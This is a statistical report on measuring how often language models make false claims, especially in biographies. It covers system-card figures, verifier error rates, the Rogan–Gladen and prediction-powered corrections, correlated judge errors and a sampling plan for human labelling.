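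OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) uses the same two measures and reports that Astra makes substantially fewer errors than GPT-5.6 Sol, the flagship released in July. OpenAI warns that the absolute rates should be much higher than in ordinary use because it selected conversations likely to produce hallucinations. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), an October update, again lists only user-flagged cases under hallucinations.

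False alarms matter less when measuring flagged conversations, because errors are common in them. If 30% of claims are false, a verifier with $s$ = 0.8 and $f$ = 0.02 raises about one false alarm for every 17 real errors it catches. Checking for one known error also avoids the compounding of verifier errors that occurs when a grader looks for any mistake in a long response.

Selecting conversations in which an older model failed should give any new model a small advantage, as thezvi points out. A user may also have flagged a correct statement, and unless somebody checked the flag, a model that repeats the statement would appear to repeat an error. The conversations can concern any subject, so the results don't show how often Astra makes false claims about people.

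The hallucination sections for GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra don't report how often the grader agreed with humans, and they don't estimate its two error rates. In another part of the GPT-5.6 card, OpenAI used language models to look for several kinds of misbehaviour, including fabricated facts, in simulated ChatGPT conversations. OpenAI played down an apparent increase in fabricated facts partly because the judge for that category "is known to have lower precision", which means a larger share of its flags were wrong.

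Low precision is hard to avoid when errors are rare. If one response in 1,000 contains a fabricated fact, and a judge catches 80% of those responses but wrongly flags 0.5% of the others, only about one flag in seven is right. OpenAI doesn't publish the judge's actual precision.

Infobae's *ChatGPT gratis responde más corto y adula menos, pero cometió más errores* (2026) reports that the 29 October version of GPT-6 Luna had higher factual error rates than the 7 October version on all six of OpenAI's measures, though lower than GPT-5.6 Luna's. OpenAI showed the rates only in a chart, without exact figures in the text. If the grader was equally reliable on both versions, the six increases are reasonable evidence that accuracy fell, but readers can't calculate by how much without $s$ and $f$.

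Other developers' figures are also hard to compare. VentureBeat's *Musk's xAI launches Grok 4.1 with lower hallucination rate on the web* gives Grok 4.1, a model from November 2025, a FActScore result of 2.97%, down from 9.89% for earlier versions. These are evidently error rates, since xAI presents the fall as an improvement. If the grader stayed the same, the error rate probably did fall, because the change is threefold and both figures come from one developer's test.

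Grok 4.1's reported hallucination rate is three times gpt-5-thinking's 1.0%, but verifier errors could reverse that ranking. If xAI's verifier caught 90% of errors and wrongly flagged 2.5% of correct claims, Grok's true rate would be about 0.5%. If OpenAI's verifier caught only 60% of errors and flagged no correct claims, gpt-5-thinking's true rate would be 1.7%. The two companies may also have given their models different access to the web or counted unsettled claims differently.

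xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) measures honesty with MASK, a set of 1,000 questions that test whether a model knowingly makes false statements. A model can pass that test and still get somebody's birthplace wrong, so MASK can't show whether a biography verifier is accurate.

*Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of the 2026 system card for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, lists tests that use questions instead of biographies. The model answered 70.2% of questions correctly on SimpleQA Verified and 70.8% on AA-Omniscience. On ECLeKTic, a multilingual test drawn from Wikipedia articles that existed in only one language, it was wrong 12.1% of the time and answered "unsure" 55.2%.

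A grader that compares a short answer with a known one doesn't have to split a text into claims or search for evidence, so it has fewer opportunities to make mistakes. But the test's designers choose which facts to ask about, so the results don't measure how often a model adds false details when it writes open-ended text about a person.

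## Correcting a reported rate with human labels

Developers could make their hallucination rates easier to interpret by having people label some of the claims. This calibration sample shows how often the verifier catches false claims and how often it flags correct ones. Researchers can then use those two rates to correct the reported hallucination rate.

### Working back to the true rate

The reported rate is $r=f+(s-f)h$, where $s$ and $f$ are the shares of false and correct claims that the verifier flags. Solving for the true error rate $h$ gives

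$$h=\frac{r-f}{s-f}$$

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 for epidemiologists, who use it to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test.

Suppose a verifier reports an error rate of 8%, catches 70% of errors ($s$ = 0.7), and wrongly flags 3% of correct claims ($f$ = 0.03). The corrected rate is 0.05/0.67, or about 7.5%. The correction is small because the missed errors and the false alarms nearly cancel out. If the verifier flagged 1% of correct claims instead, the corrected rate would be about 10%. If it flagged 6% of them, the corrected rate would be about 3%.

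### How uncertain is the corrected rate?

Researchers estimate $s$ and $f$ from a limited number of labels. Say people label 650 claims and find 50 false and 600 correct. The verifier flags 35 of the false claims (70%) and 18 of the correct ones (3%). With only 50 false claims, the true value of $s$ could plausibly be from about 55% to 82%.

The interval that Lee and colleagues recommend takes this into account, along with the chance variation in the test itself. In this report's notation, the variance of the corrected rate is approximately

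$$V=\frac{1}{(s-f)^2}\left[\frac{r(1-r)}{N}+h^2\,\frac{s(1-s)}{m_F}+(1-h)^2\,\frac{f(1-f)}{m_T}\right]$$

where $N$ is the number of claims in the test, and $m_F$ and $m_T$ are the numbers of false and correct claims in the calibration sample. The three terms in the brackets come from the uncertainty in $r$, $s$ and $f$. The 95% interval is $h\pm1.96\sqrt{V}$.

With 10,000 test claims and the 650 labels, the margin is 2.5 points, so the true rate is probably between 5% and 10%. An interval that ignored the verifier's mistakes would be 8.0% plus or minus 0.5 points, which is far too narrow. Lee and colleagues also adjust slightly for limited samples, but this hardly changes the result here.

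In simulations of a weak judge with 1,000 test answers and 200 labelled ones, the corrected interval contained the true accuracy about 95% of the time. The ordinary interval almost never did, except at a few levels of accuracy where the judge's errors cancelled out.

Running the verifier on more biographies doesn't help much. In the example, a million more test claims would reduce the margin only from 2.5 points to 2.4, because most of the uncertainty comes from the calibration sample. More than half of the uncertainty comes from $f$ alone.

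If the 650 claims are a random sample of the model's own claims, researchers can also estimate the rate from the labels alone. People found 50 false claims in 650, a rate of 7.7% with a margin of 2.0 points. This estimate is more precise than the corrected score.

Lee and colleagues worked out when the correction gives a better estimate than the human labels alone. Their condition implies that for a model with a 1% error rate, a verifier equally accurate on true and false claims would need to be about 99% accurate. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena, where users vote for the better of two chatbot responses, was accurate enough. GPT-4.1 mini did meet the condition on another benchmark, AlpacaEval.

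### When the reported rate is close to the false alarm rate

The correction gives little information about a very accurate model. Suppose the verifier reports 1.0%, catches 80% of errors, and flagged 4 of 500 correct claims in the calibration sample. Then the estimate of $f$ is 0.8% and the corrected rate is about 0.25%. But four false alarms in 500 are compatible with an $f$ from about 0.2% to 2%. If $f$ is 0.2%, the true rate would be about 1%. If $f$ is 1% or higher, false alarms could explain the whole reported rate, and the formula gives zero or a negative number.

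Researchers therefore need strong evidence that $f$, the share of correct claims the verifier wrongly flags, is low. If $f$ is 0.5%, the probability of no false alarms in $m$ independent correct claims is $0.995^m$, which falls below 5% at $m$ = 598. So it takes about 600 correct claims with no false alarms, or about 950 with one, to show with 95% confidence that $f$ is below 0.5%.

Even a verifier that flags only 0.1% of correct claims would fail this test about 45% of the time, by raising at least one false alarm in 600 claims.

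A low score is much more informative if the verifier has passed the test. If a verifier reports an error rate of 1.0%, catches 90% of errors and has a false alarm rate between zero and 0.5%, the true error rate is between about 0.6% and 1.1%, before allowing for chance variation in the reported rate.

### One labelled sample for several models

The main advantage of the Rogan–Gladen correction is that the human-labeled claims don't have to come from the model being tested. Lee and colleagues show that it still works when the calibration sample contains a different share of false claims, as long as $s$ and $f$ stay the same. Researchers could then label one model's claims and use those labels to correct the scores of many others.

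In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) tested this shortcut on multiple-choice questions. Two judges read the reasoning of two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, without the final answers, and decided whether it led to the right answer. On biology questions, Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen. The table shows the estimated difference in points, with 95% intervals in brackets.

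| Method | Mistral Large as judge | Gemma 4 31B as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Raw verdicts | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) | −11.5 (−16.5 to −6.3) |
| Rogan–Gladen, Qwen's labels used for both models | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) | −21.8 (−34.1 to −11.7) |
| Rogan–Gladen, separate labels for each model | −0.2 (−63.5 to +52.8) | −6.6 (−64.1 to +34.6) |

With shared labels, the correction made Gemma look far worse than Qwen, and neither interval came close to the true difference. Mistral Large rejected about 1% of Qwen's correct answers but 25% of Gemma's, so correcting Gemma's score with Qwen's 1% counted the extra false alarms as Gemma's mistakes. Using separate labels for each model removed the false certainty, but the intervals were too wide to be useful.

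When researchers correct model A's score with rates estimated on model B, the bias in A's error rate is

$$\frac{h_A(s_A-s_B)+(1-h_A)(f_A-f_B)}{s_B-f_B}$$

Dividing by $s_B-f_B$ magnifies any mismatch, especially when the judge barely distinguishes correct claims from incorrect ones. Fiedler's judges were weak on biology, where $s-f$ was only 0.09 to 0.53. A good biography verifier would magnify the mismatch much less, but the error rates researchers want to compare are also smaller.

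Suppose a verifier flags 80% of the false claims made by each of two models ($s$), but flags 1% of the first model's correct claims and 3% of the second's ($f$). The models' true error rates are 5% and 4%. If researchers correct both models' rates using $s$ and $f$ from the first model, they get 5% for the first and 6.4% for the second, so the more accurate model appears worse.

A verifier's false alarm rate could easily differ between two models because one writes about more famous people than the other. Suppose the verifier flags 1% of correct claims about famous people and 5% of those about obscure people. If one model writes equally about both groups and another declines to write about obscure people, the average false alarm rate will be 3% for the first model and 1% for the second, even though the rate within each group is the same for any model. Language also matters. Kim and colleagues'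 judge raised many more false alarms in Bengali than in Spanish when it used Wikipedia passages.

One model's errors may also be more plausible than another's, and so harder to catch. If the verifier catches 80% of model A's errors but only 50% of model B's, using model A's $s$ for both will make model B look more accurate than it is.

Fiedler recommends publishing $s-f$ for each model, with an interval for the difference between models. A clear difference is a reason not to share human labels between models, but sharing can still be unsafe without one. On mathematics questions, the interval for the difference in $s-f$ included zero for both judges. The two models were almost equally accurate, yet the shared correction put Gemma 5.7 to 8.9 points behind, and both intervals for that gap excluded zero.

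### Adding the average difference

Prediction-powered inference, or PPI, corrects the score without estimating $s$ and $f$. It requires a random sample of claims from the model being tested, labelled by both people and the verifier. For the example with 10,000 test claims, the calculation has three steps:

1. Average the verifier's verdicts over the whole test, counting a flag as 1 and a pass as 0. The result is 8.0%.
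2. For each of the 650 labelled claims, subtract the verifier's verdict from the human one. The 15 false claims that the verifier missed count as +1, its 18 false alarms count as −1, and the rest count as zero. The average is −3/650, or about −0.5 points.
3. Add the two results. The corrected rate is 7.5%.

As a formula, with $V$ for the verifier's verdicts and $H$ for the human ones,

$$\hat h_{\text{PPI}}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}V_i+\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}(H_j-V_j)$$

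where $N$ is the number of test claims and $n$ is the number of labelled claims. The labels remove the verifier's bias, and the large test reduces the effect of chance. A refined version, PPI++, multiplies every $V$ by a weight $\lambda$, chosen to make the estimate as precise as possible. A weight of 1 gives ordinary PPI, while a weight of 0 ignores the verifier. The best weight in this example is about 0.6.

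| Method | Estimated error rate | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| Verifier alone | 8.0% | ±0.5 points, ignoring its errors |
| 650 human labels alone | 7.7% | ±2.0 points |
| Rogan–Gladen | 7.5% | ±2.5 points |
| PPI | 7.5% | ±1.8 points |
| PPI++ | 7.6% | ±1.6 points |

To match the PPI++ margin with human labels alone, researchers would need about 1,080 of them instead of 650.

When errors are rare, ordinary PPI can be less precise than using the human labels alone. This happens, for example, if a model is wrong on 1% of claims and the verifier catches 80% of those errors but also flags 1% of correct claims. The verifier is then wrong on about 1.2% of claims, so it makes more mistakes than the model. PPI++ avoids the loss of precision by giving the verifier's verdicts less weight, but estimating the 1% rate to within 0.2 points would still take more than 6,000 randomly chosen human labels.

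PPI++ also did better than the Rogan–Gladen correction in Fiedler's biology test. With the same total number of labels as the shared correction, it correctly put Gemma ahead, but its estimates of the lead, 14.9 and 13.7 points, were about three times the true 4.8. PPI++ still needs a separate labelled sample for each model, because Fiedler shows that when one model's labels are used for another, an unbiased version of PPI++ becomes the Rogan–Gladen correction.

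### The test on 524 computer scientists

Cowen-Breen, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Multiple-Prediction-Powered Inference*, tried an extension of PPI++ on biographies that Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote of 524 computer scientists. They compared the biographies with facts that an earlier team had collected, to estimate the share of biography–fact pairs that were consistent. One pair was inconsistent because the biography gave 1945 as the year Richard Hamming joined Bell Labs, while the collected fact gave 1946.

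The cheap judge was Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite. One or more copies of it assessed each pair and wrote an explanation, and another copy used the explanations to answer yes, no or uncertain. If the answer was uncertain, the copies could reassess the pair using one another's explanations. If the answer was still uncertain after the last round, the program picked yes or no at random. Adding copies improved accuracy more than adding a second round.

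The researchers' method, MultiPPI, uses labelled pairs to estimate how closely each version of this debate matches the reference labels, then divides the budget between cheap and expensive versions. With 250 labelled pairs, it had a lower average squared error at every budget tested than the labels alone or any version of PPI++ they tried. The researchers show the size of the savings only in charts.

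The 250 "true" labels, however, were majority votes from five runs of Gemini 2.5 Pro, not human judgments. Gemini had also written the biographies, so if it got a date wrong there, it might mark the same date as correct when acting as the reference judge. Cowen-Breen and colleagues justify using Gemini's labels by citing an earlier finding that ChatGPT agreed with human labels on over 95% of 100 samples, but ChatGPT is a different model. The experiment therefore shows that a cheap judge can help estimate an expensive judge's verdicts, which is a weaker result than showing that it can save human labour.

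The test also starts from a list of known facts, so it can't measure how often a biography adds an invented award that the list doesn't mention. The researchers describe the dataset as balanced, but errors are rare in biographies by recent models, so the savings could be quite different for those biographies.

The intervals were slightly too narrow at large budgets, containing the true value about 94% of the time instead of 95%. With only 10 labelled pairs, they missed the true value much more often, and adding more automated verdicts can't make up for having so few reference labels.

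### Would more judges help?

Automated judges tend to be wrong about the same claims, so a developer who pays for several and takes a majority vote will probably gain less than if their mistakes were independent. With independent mistakes, five judges that each caught 70% of false claims would catch about 84% by majority vote.

In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) had the same model judge which of two responses was better several times, and calculated how strongly its errors correlated across runs. A correlation of 1 means that every run makes the same mistakes. On a difficult benchmark called LLMBar, the correlation was 0.94 to 0.97 for the Qwen3 models and 0.66 to 0.71 for the MiniMax models.

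Taking $K$ votes with correlation $\rho$ helps about as much as taking $K/(1+(K-1)\rho)$ independent votes. Five votes are therefore equivalent to about 1.3 independent votes at a correlation of 0.7, and to little more than one at 0.95.

The smallest Qwen3 model's accuracy rose only from 46.3% with one vote to 48.2% with five. This is a poor test of voting, because adding independent votes from a judge that is right less than half the time should lower accuracy. Yang and colleagues' predictions across all the single-model panels are stronger evidence. Their accuracy predictions were typically off by 8 to 9 points when they assumed independent errors, but by less than one point when they allowed for correlated errors.

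Mixing models from different developers didn't make their errors independent either. These results come from preference tasks, but the fact-checking judges that Pavlíček and colleagues tested also shared many of their mistakes. Majority voting helped Jain and colleagues' judges only a little.

A panel may still improve $s$ or $f$, but agreement among its judges doesn't show what those rates are. The panel's score therefore has to be corrected with human labels, just like a single judge's.

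### A sampling plan for a biography test

A test in English and Bengali could include 50 people at each of three levels of fame in each language, for a total of 300. Every model should write about the same people, and the researchers should record refusals. If each biography contains 30 claims, a model that answers every prompt produces 9,000 claims.

Say the verifier flags 5% of them, or 450. The researchers could label all 450, along with two randomly chosen passed claims from each biography, or 600 in total. This finds far more errors than labelling 1,050 claims at random, but the labelled set is no longer typical of the model's output. In each group, the error rate is

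$$h=r\,a+(1-r)\,b$$

where $a$ is the share of flagged claims that people find false and $b$ is the share of passed claims that they find false.

Suppose people find that 315 of the 450 flagged claims (70%) and 6 of the 600 passed claims (1%) are false. If we treat the 300 biographies as one group for simplicity, the error rate is 0.05 × 0.70 + 0.95 × 0.01, or about 4.5%. The verifier catches about 79% of errors and flags about 1.6% of correct claims. Calculating those last two rates without correcting for the sample's excess of flagged claims would give 98% and 19%.

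Because biographies differ in length, researchers also need to weight each labelled claim in the average by the number of passed claims it represents. With two labelled claims per biography, each has a weight of 20 in a biography with 40 passed claims and 5 in a biography with 10.

Researchers should calculate the rate separately for each level of fame and language before combining the results, much as Lee and colleagues suggest for short and long responses. But each of the six groups has only 100 labelled claims that the checker passed. Even if all 100 are correct, up to 3% of the group's passed claims could be false. A study that focuses on obscure people needs more labelled claims about them.

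Labelling two passed claims per person is better than labelling whole biographies, because errors about one person tend to occur together. If the correlation between claims in the same biography is 0.1, 600 claims from 20 people provide about as much information as 154 independent claims, while two claims from each of 300 people provide about as much as 545. Correlation between claims about the same person also reduces the information from the 600-claim test for false alarms.

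For the same reason, researchers should calculate intervals by resampling people instead of claims. When comparing models, they should keep all the models' biographies of a person together, as Fiedler did with the two models' answers to each question.

Two people should label each claim without knowing the verifier's verdict or which model wrote the biography, and a third should settle disagreements. They should run their own web searches instead of starting from the verifier's links. At four minutes per claim and $25 an hour, labelling 1,050 claims twice takes 140 hours and costs $3,500 per model, plus the third person's time.

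The labellers should also check a few complete biographies for false statements that the splitter left out, because those won't appear in any sample of extracted claims. If the labellers can't settle some claims, the researchers can calculate the rate twice, once counting those claims as correct and once as false, and publish both figures.
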